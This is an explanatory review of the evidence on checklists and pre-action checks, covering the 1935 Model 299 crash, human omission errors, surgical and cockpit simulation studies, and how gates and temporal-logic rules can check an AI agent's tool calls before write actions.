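# Checklists and Pre-Action Checks: The Evidence from People and from AI Agents

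## What a checklist does, and where the practice came from

A checklist is a written list of steps or conditions that someone goes through at a fixed point in a task, such as before take-off or before a surgeon's first incision. Its users mostly know the steps already, but even competent people can leave out something they have done hundreds of times. A checklist is meant to prevent such omissions rather than teach the task as a manual does. Pilots, surgical teams, divers and nuclear plant operators use checklists, and software developers now build similar checks into AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision.

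### The Model 299

Histories of the checklist usually begin with a plane crash at Wright Field, Ohio, on 30 October 1935. Walter Boyne, a former director of the National Air and Space Museum, describes it in *The Checklist* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2013). The US Army Air Corps was choosing a new bomber, and Boeing's four-engined Model 299 was the favourite. Major Ployer Hill, an experienced test pilot, was flying the Model 299 for the first time. Lieutenant Donald Putt was his co-pilot, and Boeing's chief test pilot, Leslie Tower, sat behind them. The aircraft took off at about 74 miles an hour, pitched up far more steeply than normal, stalled at around 300 feet, and crashed and burned on the field. Hill and Tower died of their injuries.

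The Model 299 had a new cockpit lever that locked the elevator and rudder to keep the wind from throwing them about on the ground. Earlier aircraft used a piece of wood with a red streamer for this, according to a first-person account, apparently Putt's, in the Air Force Historical Foundation's *30 Oct 1935*. The new locking pins were hidden inside the machinery, so the crew no longer had a visible reminder that the controls were locked. The Army's board of investigation concluded that the elevator was locked in a slightly raised position at take-off. A pilot would feel little difference on the runway. Once the aircraft was flying, the force on the elevator grew with the square of the airspeed and drove the nose up until the wings stalled.

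The board's findings, printed in the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Model 299 Crash*, leave three possibilities open: nobody tried to release the lock, the pilot pressed the handle only part of the way, or he pressed it fully and the pin stuck. The board had no evidence that the mechanism had ever failed before. Putt, who survived the crash, had few doubts in later life that the lock was forgotten. Schultz (2012), in *Where did checklists come from*, quotes him from a 1974 interview: "When we taxied out, for some reason we were in a hurry." The popular version, that the pilot simply forgot, is the best-supported reading, though part of that support is one survivor's memory nearly forty years later.

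The Air Corps ordered thirteen more of the aircraft for testing, and twelve of them had reached the 2nd Bombardment Group in Virginia by August 1937. According to Schamel's *How the Pilot's Checklist Came About*, the group's pilots wrote four checklists (take-off, flight, before landing, after landing), and the twelve aircraft then flew 1.8 million miles without a serious accident. This record is very weak evidence for the effect of the checklists alone, because Schamel also credits careful planning and rigorous training, the crews knew that one more accident would end the programme, and no comparison group flew the same bomber without a checklist.

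The practice began earlier, and Boyne describes several forerunners. In 1911 Benjamin Foulois, an Army pilot, wrote a rule that pilot and mechanic must each inspect the aircraft independently before every flight and report the result. An Army procedure of about 1915 included checks of the tension of the wires and the pressure of the tyres. A British squadron commander's notes on the Bristol Fighter, from March 1918, are laid out much like a modern checklist, and a US order of 1919 has 33 items. Pilots generally had to learn such material by heart, but it is doubtful that reading a list in the cockpit was new in the 1930s. Degani and Wiener (1990), in *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, a report for NASA, mention checklists on US Air Service aeroplanes as early as 1920.

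The best evidence on the 1930s comes from surviving flight manuals. Bohn's draft paper *Not Flying by the Book* (2013) identifies two manuals from 1937 as probably the first in the world with formal procedures and checklists. One is for a Navy dive bomber and dates from April, and the other is the Army's manual for the B-17 (originally the Model 299), dated July. Bohn counts three checklists in the B-17 manual, with 30 items in total, while Schamel has four lists. Bohn's copy is a revision from May 1940, so we can't be sure from it what checklists pilots used in 1937. Boyne seems about right that the idea had been around for decades and that the crash made it an established practice.

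The lists then grew, and by 1944 the pilot and co-pilot of a B-17 had nine of them for the same phases of flight, with 72 steps. The Army's training manual called the checklist the "only sure safeguard" against pilot error. Other air forces were reluctant to use checklists. The wartime Luftwaffe used none, according to Bohn, and experienced pilots nearly everywhere disliked following set procedures. Today US regulators require every airline to have a cockpit check procedure designed so that crews don't have to rely on memory.

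### Omissions, slips, lapses and mistakes

An omission error is a required step that nobody carries out. A commission error is a step that somebody carries out wrongly or should not have carried out. Both terms describe what went wrong without specifying the cause.

Psychologists have a second set of terms for why errors happen. *Checklists*, a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), divides tasks into those that people do on autopilot and those that need active planning. Failures on autopilot are slips, which come from distraction, fatigue or wandering attention. Failures of planning are mistakes, which often come from inexperience or poor training. Many writers also distinguish the lapse, in which a person forgets an intended step, and keep "slip" for an action that doesn't go as intended. A nurse who reaches for one vial and picks up a similar one by accident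 has made a slip. If she means to label a syringe but forgets, that is a lapse. If she gives the wrong dose because she thinks it is correct, she has made a mistake, and a checklist item that reads "give the dose" will not help her.

The board's three possible explanations for the Model 299 crash show why these distinctions matter. If Hill never touched the handle, the error was an omission, and presumably a lapse. If he pressed it halfway, it was a commission error and a slip. If the pin stuck, he made no error in releasing the lock. A checklist item that reads "controls unlocked" helps mainly in the first case, because a pilot who remembers pressing the handle will answer yes in the other two. An item that has him move the controls through their full travel and watch the elevator follow would catch all three, because it doesn't rely on his memory. Pilots of the time ordinarily made this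 check, but apparently nobody did that morning.

AHRQ recommends checklists for slips, which it says cause most errors in health care. For diagnostic errors, which involve faulty reasoning, it suggests that training, supervision and decision support may help more than checklists. Research on the psychology of memory and attention addresses why people skip steps they know well.

### The forms a check can take

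There are two basic ways to use a checklist. In read-do, people carry out each step as it is read from the list. One pilot reads out "flaps", and the other sets them and announces the new position. Degani and Wiener, who call this method a "do-list", point out that the list is the only safeguard, so when an interruption makes the crew lose their place, they can easily miss an item without noticing. In do-confirm, people do the work from memory and then use the list to verify it. A pilot sets up the aircraft for landing, then runs down the card to check that the wheels and flaps are where they should be. A step is left undone only if the pilot misses it both while doing the work and while checking it.

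Challenge and response adds a second person. In the airline version, one pilot reads the item, both look at the instrument or lever, and the other pilot states its condition aloud. The crew has normally set everything already, so this is a form of do-confirm. Degani and Wiener found that most airlines preferred challenge and response or a mixture that included it.

The surgical time-out extends the same idea to a whole team. Just before the first incision, everyone stops and confirms aloud the patient's identity, the operation and the part of the body. Pointing and calling, a Japanese railway practice, requires no list or partner. A driver approaching a signal points at it and says aloud what it shows. Experimenters have since tested the practice in the laboratory.

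Two other forms of check are built into machines. A confirmation prompt is a request for a person to approve an action, such as deleting forty files, before it runs. An interlock prevents an action until a condition is met. For example, a microwave oven will not start with its door open, and a payment system can block a transfer that lacks a second approval.

These forms differ in strength, depending on what happens when somebody skips the check. Reminders such as the red streamer, the card in the cockpit and the pointing hand work only if someone notices them. They don't prevent the next step, so an aircraft can take off even if its crew never looked at the card.

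A required sign-off is stronger, because somebody has to tick, sign or answer before the work goes on. But people can sign without looking. Researchers use "fidelity" to mean how completely and attentively people carry out a checklist, and it can be very low even when every item is signed. Most confirmation prompts also belong at this level, because the software waits only for a click.

A gate is a mechanism outside the person or agent that blocks an action until its conditions are met. Interlocks are the simplest example, and the Model 299 had an unintended one. With the elevator locked in its highest position, the pilot could not have climbed into his seat without first releasing the controls, so the board ruled out that position. The elevator was locked in the other raised position, which left him room to sit down.

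A gate must check a condition independently and be able to stop the action. Most of the electronic checklists that Degani and Wiener describe would not let a pilot advance to the next list until he had dealt with every skipped item, but they relied on his own acknowledgement and blocked only the next list. On one manufacturer's device he could switch to another list anyway, which erased the skipped items from memory. The Airbus A320 of the same period checked independently, since its computer sensed the state of the systems and cleared an item only once the crew had done it. But it only displayed the result and could not stop the crew from acting.

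Gates also have a drawback that reminders mostly avoid. A gate enforces a condition someone set in advance, so it blocks a correct action when the condition does not fit the case. This is a false alarm, a term that also covers a check that flags something harmless without blocking it. A pilot can ignore an item on a card that makes no sense in the situation, but getting past a gate takes an override, which gives people a way to skip the check.

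### Where a check sits in an AI agent's work

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot cancel a booking or delete a file on its own. To turn it into an agent, developers add a harness, which is ordinary software that passes information to the model and carries out the commands it produces. Each command is a tool call. Some tool calls only read information, such as a customer's reservation. Others, called write actions, change something, for example by cancelling the reservation, issuing a refund or overwriting a file.

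Suppose an airline's agent has instructions to look up the fare rules, and to get the customer's consent to any fee, before it cancels a ticket. With a pre-action check in place, meaning a verification that must happen before a given action, each turn of the work goes like this:

1. The harness gives the model its instructions, the customer's request and a record of everything done so far.
2. The model proposes an action, in this case a tool call to cancel the ticket.
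3. The check compares the proposal with its conditions. Does the record show a look-up of the fare rules? Has the customer agreed to the fee?
4. If so, the harness executes the call and adds the result to the record. If not, it sends the proposal back with the reason, and the model tries again.

Without the check, the harness executes an action as soon as the agent proposes it. Write actions are the natural place for a check, because an agent can usually repeat a bad look-up with little harm but may not be able to recover a cancelled ticket.

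The older forms all have counterparts in AI agents. A list of steps in the model's instructions works like a cockpit card. Telling the model to review its work before it acts is a form of do-confirm, and a second model that examines the proposal does the job of the other pilot. The system can show a person a confirmation prompt. The developer can also build a gate by writing the condition into the harness, so that the cancellation cannot run until the look-up is in the record.

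Gates are much easier to install for an AI agent than in a 1935 bomber. A pilot moves the levers directly, so an engineer would have to redesign the aircraft to put a gate in between. An agent's tool calls already pass through software, where a few lines of code may be enough. But the gate protects only the route that the code covers, and an agent that can also run programs of its own may have another way to reach the booking system.

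The evidence has to show whether checks reduce omitted steps, whether fewer omissions lead to better outcomes, and whether either result holds for agents. A hospital could halve its omissions and see no change in deaths if the omitted steps had little effect on mortality. It is even less certain that findings about people apply to agents. A model does not get tired, no radio call interrupts it halfway down the list, and its instructions are usually in its context when it acts. It can still omit a step, and a remedy designed for human forgetting may or may not address the cause.

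## Theory: why steps get left out and which omissions a check can catch

Leaving out a necessary step is the most common human error, according to James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. His chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* divides an action into four stages. A person has to plan the action, remember the intention until the right moment, carry out the action in the right place in the sequence, and notice if it is missing when checking the work. An omission can begin at any of these stages, which Reason takes as strong grounds for expecting omissions to outnumber other errors. The argument isn't conclusive, since all four breakdowns could be rare. The ranking also depends on how one classifies errors. Reason attributes about 40% of absent-minded slips to strong habits, but many of these could also count as omissions because the person left out the step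 they intended to take.

One of Reason's examples is a 1982 bus crash in Wales. The driver took a double-decker under a low railway bridge, which sheared off the top deck and killed six people. He normally drove the route in a single-decker, and he told the inquest, "It was not in my mind that I was driving a double-decker bus." Reason names three conditions that make errors like this more likely: a routine task in familiar surroundings, a change in the plan or the surroundings, and attention taken up by a worry or a distraction. At least two of them applied to the driver. Experience offers little protection, because skill lets people act without paying attention.

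### Which steps people leave out

Some steps are easier to forget than others, whoever is doing the work. Reason (2002), in *Combating omission errors through task analysis and good reminders*, argued that these steps have recognisable features, so an organisation can find them before anything goes wrong. His main example is a photocopier. Albert, who compiled a digest of the paper for the journal that published it, reports that 95 people rated 15 possible omissions in a copying task. They rated leaving the last original in the machine as the most common, as Reason had predicted. The ratings show only what people believe they forget.

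Several things make that last sheet easy to forget. The person came for copies and has them all once the final copy comes out. Removing the original is the last step, when their attention has moved on to the next job. The lid also hides the sheet. Finally, the person had to take each earlier original off the glass to make room for the next one, but nothing forces them to remove the last.

Psychologists call it a post-completion error when someone finishes the main task and forgets a step that remains, such as collecting the change from a vending machine. People are also prone to leave out steps that the previous action doesn't lead into, steps that come just after an interruption, and steps that depart from a habit.

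Reason's method is therefore to break a task into its steps, judge how likely people are to omit each one, and put reminders where the risk is highest. *Predicting dispensing errors in community pharmacies* uses a task analysis of this general kind to split the dispensing of a prescription into nine sub-tasks and identify 88 potential errors. Of these, 28 are in producing the labels and 28 are in the final check of the medicines. In all, 29 of the 88 concern checking. These are predictions, not counts of real errors, but they illustrate that a check is itself a step, which people can omit or do badly like any other.

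### Remembering to act later

Prospective memory means remembering to do something later, when a time or a cue arrives. Dismukes and Nowinski, in *Prospective Memory, Concurrent Task Management, and Pilot Error*, distinguish it by an intention to act later, a delay before the action is possible, and the lack of any explicit prompt when the moment comes. A pilot who forgets the flaps usually knows that they are needed and would say so if a colleague asked, but fails to remember them at the right moment without being asked.

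Gilles Einstein and Mark McDaniel developed the standard laboratory test around 1990. The experimenter explains a task that will keep the participant busy, then tells them to press a key whenever a particular word appears. Other tasks follow, so that the participant can't keep rehearsing the instruction. The main task then begins, with no further mention of the key. The participant has to notice the word, recognise it as a cue and stop the main task to press the key. Researchers have since built tests on the same idea for AI agents.

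Highly trained people also omit steps. Dismukes counts 27 major airline accidents in the United States between 1987 and 2001 in which crew error was a cause or a contributing factor. In five of them, the pilots inadvertently omitted a normal step, and the omission played a central role. That is a substantial share, but the data cover only accidents, so we can't tell from them how often crews omit a step and land safely, or how many omissions their checklists caught. When all five accidents happened, the industry already had written procedures, checklists and a rule that the two pilots check each other.

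Interruptions make omissions more likely because people lose their place. Reason describes someone returning to a half-finished task and asking himself where he was. If he overestimates his progress, he omits a step, and if he underestimates it, he repeats one. Either mistake is easy in a routine task, since people barely notice actions they perform automatically. Someone in the shower can't always remember whether he has already shampooed his hair, and if he has, the shampoo has washed away.

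An interruption also creates a new intention, to go back and finish the task, but nothing prompts the person to do so. Dodhia and Dismukes (2008) point to emergency medicine, where interruptions are constant and staff forget actions they meant to perform. They also observe that memory researchers had studied the problem very little.

One explanation, the memory-for-goals model, is that people recall the next step if they have retrieved it recently or something in view reminds them of it. McCurry and Trafton tested the effect of practice by repeatedly interrupting people at the same step of a computerised system for ordering drugs. Errors fell with practice, but the results suggested that people had got better at that particular step, not at resuming in general. If so, teaching staff to cope with interruptions may help less than leaving a visible marker where they stopped.

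### What a reminder needs

Reason gives five criteria for a good reminder. It should be conspicuous, so that it attracts attention at the critical moment, and contiguous, meaning close to the step in time and place. It should supply the context (when and where to act) and the content (what to do). It should also let people count off the steps to see whether any remain. The red streamer on the older control locks met the first two criteria very well because it hung on the lock that the pilot had to remove.

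Albert reports that Reason also asked 147 undergraduates how they remembered necessary tasks, and then asked ten academic psychologists how well these strategies met the five criteria. Sticky notes, diary entries and lists were the most common. Experiments are better evidence than popularity that a reminder works. Finstad (2006) describes one by McDaniel, Einstein and two colleagues, in which a small blue dot in the corner of the screen overcame the harmful effect of interruptions. The dot had no words on it, but participants already knew what they had to do and needed only a signal that something was pending. A reminder for someone who knows the task can apparently leave out most of the content.

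A cue works only if it is noticed. An automated voice calling "Gear, Gear" is a good cue for a pilot who has forgotten the landing gear, because it is hard to ignore and refers to only one action. The pilot has to keep watching for a fainter cue, which takes attention away from flying.

People can also create their own cues. *Reminders Through Association* (Rogers and Milkman, 2016) notes that people often fail to follow through simply because they forget when the opportunity arises, and proposes tying the intention to a cue that will be there at the time. A related method is to decide in advance exactly when and where to act. Medical Xpress (2012), reporting on Dismukes's work, puts the gain from such plans at up to two to four times for tasks such as exercising, taking medicine and doing homework, which people often fail to do at all. That figure can't be carried over to skilled professional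 work, because a surgeon who already completes a step 99% of the time can't double that rate.

A checklist meets the last of Reason's criteria better than most reminders do, because a printed card lists what to do and lets the user tick off each item. But the card is not very conspicuous, and remembering to pick it up is itself a prospective memory task. This is why organisations attach the checklist to an event that is hard to miss, such as the moment before the first incision, and why a gate can be useful even when the list behind it is ordinary.

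### How much a check catches

Small omission rates add up over a long procedure. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a person omits each one 1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of completing all 20 is 0.99²⁰, or 81.8%, so 18.2% of runs miss at least one step. In general, with n steps and an omission rate of p per step, the share of runs with at least one omission is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

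A check that catches 80% of omissions lowers the rate to 0.2% per step, so 3.9% of 20-step runs (1 − 0.998²⁰) still miss at least one step. This assumes that the checker is equally likely to catch any omission, whatever its cause. If the checker shares the doer's distraction or blind spot and catches only 30%, the rate is 0.7% per step and 13.1% of runs still miss at least one.

Whether adding another check makes up for a weak one depends on why the first is weak. Suppose that five-eighths of all omissions come from a cause that affects both the doer and the checker, such as a hidden lever that neither can see. The checker catches none of these and 80% of the rest, which gives the overall figure of 30%. The table shows the effect of adding more checks in this case.

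| Checks on a 20-step task, 1% omission rate per step | Runs that miss at least one step |
|---|---|
| None | 18.2% |
| One independent check that catches 80% | 3.9% |
| Two independent checks that each catch 80% | 0.8% |
| One check with the shared blind spot | 13.1% |
| Two checks with the same blind spot | 12.1% |
| Any number of checks with the same blind spot | never below 11.8% |
| One check with the blind spot and one independent check that catches 80% | 2.8% |

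A second check that shares the first one's blind spot removes about one percentage point, compared with more than ten for a check that doesn't. Independence therefore matters as much as the number of checks, and far more in this example.

The numbers are illustrative, and real omissions aren't spread evenly across runs. A crew may leave out four steps on one hurried flight and none on the next nineteen. The average would still be 0.2 omissions per run, but only 5% of runs would contain one, rather than 18.2%. Haste can also affect both the person doing the steps and the person checking them.

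In the airline manual that Loukopoulos, Dismukes and Barshi examined, the first officer ran a short After Start checklist silently and from memory, then announced it complete. This check had hardly any independence, because if he had lost track of the procedure, the same memory would supply the answers to the checklist. Challenge and response is better because it involves both pilots, but a single radio call can distract them at the same moment. A second AI model may seem independent of the first and still miss the same step if both work from instructions that leave it out.

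A check can also change how people behave. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which participants prescribed drugs with and without computer alerts. They made omission errors, meaning they let through a prescribing error that an alert should flag, in 49.1% of scenarios without alerts and 8.3% of scenarios with correct alerts. When the computer was supposed to show an alert but didn't, the rate rose to 77.8%. Presumably participants took the absence of an alert as a sign that the prescription was safe.

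This makes the calculation above too optimistic, because it assumes the doer's omission rate stays at 1%. If people relax because they expect the check to catch their errors, and their rate rises to 5%, a check that catches 80% of omissions only brings the rate back to 1%.

### What a gate can't enforce

A software gate can't fail through inattention, so it avoids one cause of correlated failure, but it is limited in the kinds of rules it can enforce. Fred Schneider's "Enforceable Security Policies" (2000) considers a monitor that watches a program run and halts it before it breaks a rule. Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violation always happens at a definite point and can't be repaired afterward. "No refund before approval" is a safety property because approving a refund after the money has gone out doesn't undo the violation.

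Jay Ligatti and colleagues extended the theory in 2005. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) apply it to AI agents in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* and state that a monitor that can only refuse actions cannot force one. For example, it can stop a refund, but if the refund goes through, it can't make anyone send the customer a confirmation.

Temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, shows exactly where the difference lies. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, use a version for sequences that come to an end, as an agent's session does. They use it to write the rules for ContrAgent, a system that checks an agent's tool calls. Each formula is true or false of a completed sequence of actions. The symbols needed here are:

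- ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or", and → means "if … then".
- G ("always") means that what follows holds now and at every later point.
- F ("eventually") means that what follows holds now or at some later point.
- U ("until") joins two conditions. The one on the right must hold at some point, and the one on the left must hold at every point before that.

The rule that no refund may come before approval is a precedence rule:

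**(¬refund U approval) ∨ G ¬refund**

The rule holds if either no refund occurs until an approval has occurred, or no refund ever occurs. The second half is needed because "until" requires the approval to happen eventually. With the first half alone, the agent would break the rule in a session where a customer only asked about opening hours, because nobody approved anything. Xiao and colleagues also give an example of a contract that does require an approval to occur, which is a legitimate but different rule.

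The formula also has a gap, because after one approval it allows any number of refunds. A gate enforces the rule as written, which can easily differ slightly from what the developer meant. A developer who wants a fresh approval for each refund has to write a stricter rule.

The rule that every refund must lead to a confirmation is a response rule:

**G(refund → F confirmation)**

If a refund occurs at any point in the session, a confirmation must occur at that point or later. More generally, whenever the trigger occurs, the response must occur at the same point or later. This rule is also satisfied when no refund is made.

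If the agent gets approval, issues the refund and stops, it follows the precedence rule but breaks the response rule. A gate could not have prevented this, because the approval and the refund were both correct. The confirmation could still have come at any point before the session ended, so the rule was broken only at the end, when there was no action left to block. ContrAgent keeps such rules pending and, at the end of the session, sends the agent a message about each one that is still open. It records a failure if the agent does nothing.

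An obligation is easier to enforce when it has a deadline. Xiao and colleagues write such a rule as G(trigger → X response), which means that whenever the trigger occurs, the agent's next action must be the response. A gate can then refuse any other action until the agent performs the required one. The agent cannot continue without doing the step, but it can still leave the step undone by stopping.

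The limit applies only to monitors that can do nothing except refuse actions. Ligatti and colleagues also studied monitors that can insert actions. A harness could send the confirmation itself after every refund, so the agent would not have to remember to do it. This works well for a fixed message but is much harder when the missing step needs judgement, such as explaining to a customer why her refund was smaller than she expected.

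### Which check suits which omission

A gate can catch an omitted step if a later action depends on it, that action passes through the gate, and the record shows whether the step took place. Looking up the fare rules before cancelling a ticket meets all three conditions, but the gate can't check whether the agent read the rules properly, because the record shows only that the agent requested them. Zhang and colleagues describe a gate that rejects steps that are blocked, cancelled or already done. It can't reject a step the agent never attempts, and they list omissions among the errors that remain possible.

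Reason's photocopier example looks like a hard case for gates. People tend to forget a step that comes after the goal when no later action requires it, and a gate can't enforce such a step. The steps that are easiest to protect with a gate are often ones people would have remembered anyway while doing the work.

Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the order of steps. Many cash machines return the card before they dispense the money, so customers have to take the card to get their cash. Michael Byrne and Elizabeth Davis tested a similar change in a laboratory task in 2006, requiring the leftover step before people could complete the task. This eliminated post-completion errors, while praise and reports of poor performance did no better than practice alone. For an AI agent, the equivalent is to have the gate block the agent from closing the session while a confirmation is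 outstanding. The gate still can't produce the confirmation, but it prevents the agent from reporting the job as finished without it.

If nothing later depends on a step and delaying it does harm, the reminder has to come when the step is due. A nurse who forgets to give a drug at two o'clock can carry on with every other task, and a check at the end of the shift would find the missed dose hours too late. She needs a cue that she will notice at two o'clock, preferably one she doesn't have to look for. Better still, the organisation can rearrange the work so that people have fewer things to remember for later and fewer tasks to do at once, as Loukopoulos and colleagues recommend for cockpits.

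An end-of-task check suits steps that no later step depends on and that can still be done late. For example, someone can take the original out of the photocopier after making the last copy, or send a confirmation after issuing a refund. Whoever does the check should look for the result, by lifting the lid or searching the record for the sent message, rather than rely on memory.

None of these checks will find a step that nobody put on the list or wrote into the rule at the planning stage, because the checker works from that same list or rule.

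## Experiments with people in laboratories and simulators

Omissions are hard to count in ordinary work because a skipped step usually leaves no record. In a simulator, researchers decide in advance which steps are required and then watch whether people take each one. They can also stage the same kinds of emergency with and without a checklist, which would be very hard to do with real emergencies.

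### Simulated crises in the operating room

The best-known of these experiments is *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists* (Arriaga, Bader and Wong, 2013), published in the New England Journal of Medicine. Seventeen operating-room teams from three hospitals worked through 106 simulated emergencies. Each team had crisis checklists for a randomly assigned half of its scenarios and worked from memory in the others. Because each team was compared with itself, differences in skill between teams can't explain the result.

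Teams spent six hours in the simulator, according to *Checklist improves crisis management*, a trade report on the trial. The simulated crises included cardiac arrest, heavy bleeding, air in the bloodstream and malignant hyperthermia, a dangerous reaction to anaesthetic drugs. Each team had anaesthesia staff, nurses, surgical technologists and a mock surgeon (Medical Xpress, 2013). Few real surgeons volunteered, according to *Surgical crisis checklists improve performance during operating room crisis simulations* (Ho and Succi, 2013). The shortage probably matters little, because nurses and anaesthetists are responsible for most of the steps that the researchers scored.

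The teams missed 23% of the life-saving steps when working from memory and 6% when using checklists. All 17 teams did better with the checklists, which would be very unlikely if the checklists made no difference. Almost all participants (97%) said they would want the checklist used if they were the patient.

The checklists therefore removed about three-quarters of the omissions, close to the 80% in the worked example earlier. The difference is larger over a whole crisis than for a single step. If a crisis has four life-saving steps and a team misses each one independently, it misses at least one in 65% of crises without the checklists and in 22% with them.

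But 23% is a very high omission rate for trained people. Arriaga and colleagues studied events that are fairly common in a large hospital but rare for any one clinician. Some of the missed steps were presumably lapses, and others were steps the team had never learned well or couldn't recall under stress. A crisis checklist helps with both, so it works partly as a manual. The trial is therefore strong evidence for having a list at hand in a rare emergency, but weaker evidence for running through a list before an operation the team performs every week, where people know every item and the omission rate without a list is presumably much lower.

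The researchers developed their measure in a pilot study two years earlier, *Crisis checklists for the operating room* (Ziewacz, Arriaga and Bader, 2011). They picked 12 common crises, identified 46 essential steps for managing them and wrote a checklist for each crisis. Two teams, 11 people in all, then completed eight simulations each, half of them with a checklist. Adherence to the essential steps was significantly better with a checklist. Two teams are too few to estimate the size of the effect, and the later trial has largely replaced this result.

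The same researchers chose the crises, the steps to score and the items on the lists. This was legitimate, since they drew the steps from medical evidence, but it meant the checklists fitted the scenarios unusually well. A real patient may have two problems at once, or one that isn't in the booklet.

*A simulation-based pilot study of crisis checklists in the emergency department* describes six teams using checklists that the researchers had tailored to their hospital. Adherence was again much better with the checklists. The reader chose the intended checklist in 11 of the 12 runs, but in the other run started on a different one and took 161 seconds to switch. That is a long delay in a medical emergency, and choosing the right checklist is probably harder when the case wasn't written to match one.

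Other simulations have found similar gains. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams*, a study protocol that reviews the earlier work, cites one in a mock intensive care unit, where the number of key items staff performed rose from seven to nine. In another, on a mock surgical ward, the share of critical steps omitted fell from 33% to 10%.

The main exception is a randomised trial in primary care. *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions* tested staff in simulations at their own clinics and found that checklists had no significant effect on care. The researchers point out that the operating-room trial used volunteers in a simulation centre, who may not perform as staff do at work. Their observations suggest that poor technique also contributed to the result. Staff used the adrenaline auto-injector incorrectly in 76% of instances,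 and many teams struggled to ventilate the patient with a bag and mask. These are commission errors by people who had remembered the step, so a reminder could do little to help.

### Pointing and calling

Pointing and calling has spread beyond the railways, and Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare teaches it to staff in care facilities. The worker looks at the object, points at it and names it, then raises the hand to the ear and pauses to check that everything is in order. If it is, the worker lowers the hand towards the object and calls "yoshi" ("good"). *Does finger pointing toward drug names prevent confusion between similar names* (Mitobe and Higuchi, 2016) describes how health workers in Japan also customarily point at drugs and prescriptions as they prepare medicines.

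The ministry supports its advice with a 1994 experiment in which Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute measured how often people pressed the wrong button.

| What people did | Wrong presses |
|---|---|
| Neither pointed nor called | 2.38% |
| Called only | 1.0% |
| Pointed only | 0.75% |
| Pointed and called | 0.38% |

Pointing and calling together cut errors by 84%, to a rate of 0.38%. Calling alone left 42% of the errors and pointing alone left 32%, so if the two worked independently, the combination would leave about 13%, or a rate of 0.32%, which is close to the observed rate. Pointing and calling seem to add to each other much as independent checks do, although the ministry's chart has no sample sizes or margins of error, and the small difference between the two may be chance.

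Haga, Akatsuka and Shiroto (1996) tested pointing and calling in *Laboratory experiment for verifying the effectiveness of “finger-pointing and call”*, and Japanese workplaces still use the results in training. The participants pressed buttons, a very artificial task in which a wrong press is a commission error. They already knew when to act and only had to act correctly, whereas a railway driver who has forgotten about a signal will not point at it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that pointing and calling improves a check that people are already making, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they will remember to make it.

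*Human error prevention effect of point and call check* (Shigemori, Sato and colleagues, 2013) reports five experiments on five possible reasons why pointing and calling helps, including that it draws the eyes to the object faster and strengthens the memory of it. In a small eye-tracking test with ten people in each group, pointing brought the gaze closer to the target and kept it there longer. But when the experimenters slightly altered the last figure, only three of the people who pointed noticed, compared with two of those who didn't point.

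In a bachelor's thesis, *タイムプレッシャーが指差呼称の効果と行動変容に及ぼす影響*, Kajita (2017) repeated the experiment under time pressure with a task closer to everyday life, comparing items to see whether they matched. Pointing and calling again reduced errors but did not improve memory. However, the task involved some searching, and Kajita acknowledges that pointing may have reduced errors only by making the search easier. A second experiment used a modified task and looked at how people carried out the practice. Under time pressure they responded faster, possibly by shortening each part of the routine, and they seem to have paid little attention to the pointing itself. This is thin evidence, but it fits the general worry about fidelity, because people in a hurry may keep making the gesture but stop using it to check.

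### Electronic checklists in the cockpit

Pointing makes a person look more carefully at the item being checked, whereas an electronic checklist can check the item itself. In the winter of 1990, NASA's Ames Research Center tested how this affects pilots. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, compared two electronic designs with a paper card in a simulator of an advanced twin-engined airliner. Segal (1994) later reanalysed the video recordings in *Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications*, which describes the set-up in detail.

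Twelve two-pilot crews from one major US airline took part, and the researchers randomly assigned four crews to each type of checklist. With the paper card, as on an ordinary flight, one pilot read the items aloud and the crew had to check the aircraft's state themselves.

The second type, the manual-sensed checklist, ran on a touchscreen. When a pilot touched an item such as "Flaps 25", the computer checked the position of the flaps. If the setting was wrong, the item turned amber; otherwise, the list moved to the next item. After the last item, the computer showed the incomplete items again, and the pilots had to complete or override them.

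The computer could sense about 70% of the items on the automatic-sensed checklist. As soon as a pilot opened the list, the computer scanned the aircraft and showed the completed ones in green. The pilots dealt only with the remaining items, which were either steps they had not yet done or steps the computer couldn't sense, such as notifying the cabin.

Both electronic designs protect well against losing one's place in the list, the main weakness of paper checklists. Boorman (2001), of Boeing, argues in *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists* that such systems reduce or eliminate several types of error that crews make with paper, including skipped items. However, Degani and Palmer found evidence of a "potential down-side" to a checklist that fully duplicates the pilots' own monitoring.

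The problem is in the confirm step of do-confirm. With a paper card, a pilot confirms the flap setting by looking at the flap indicator. With the automatic version, the line is already green before anyone has looked, and the easiest thing to do is accept it. The designers meant the computer's check to add to the crew's. If the crew relies on it instead of looking, there is still only one check, and the crew will probably miss any fault that the sensor misses.

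*Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) identifies the same shift in crews who judged the aircraft's state from the checklist instead of from its systems. In the electronic prescribing experiment, people missed more errors when an expected alert failed to appear than when they had no alerts at all. Crews could make the same mistake if an electronic checklist showed a green mark for a flap that hadn't moved.

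### Which engine to shut down

The NASA crews trained in the simulator for a day and then flew four short legs. On the last, from San Francisco to Los Angeles, the researchers staged an emergency. Ground staff had warned the crew of birds near the end of the runway. Just after take-off, an engine fire warning came on for nine seconds and went out, with no other sign of fire. The crew of another aircraft reported over the radio that they had hit birds. Both engines had lost power, but the right one was in much worse condition and produced very little thrust. The pilots could also hear a low vibration.

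All twelve crews got back to San Francisco safely, but six shut down the left engine, which was the better of the two. Segal reports from Mosier's analysis that one of the four crews with a paper checklist made this error, as did five of the eight with an electronic one.

The groups were too small for any statistical analysis to make this finding conclusive, and Segal notes that Mosier did not analyze it rigorously. If six of the twelve crews would have shut down the left engine whatever checklist they had, random assignment would still put one or none of those six in the paper group 27% of the time. The count also combines the two electronic designs, so it can't show whether more automation made the error more likely. Only four crews had the automatic-sensed checklist, so at least one of the five errors came from a crew that had to touch every item.

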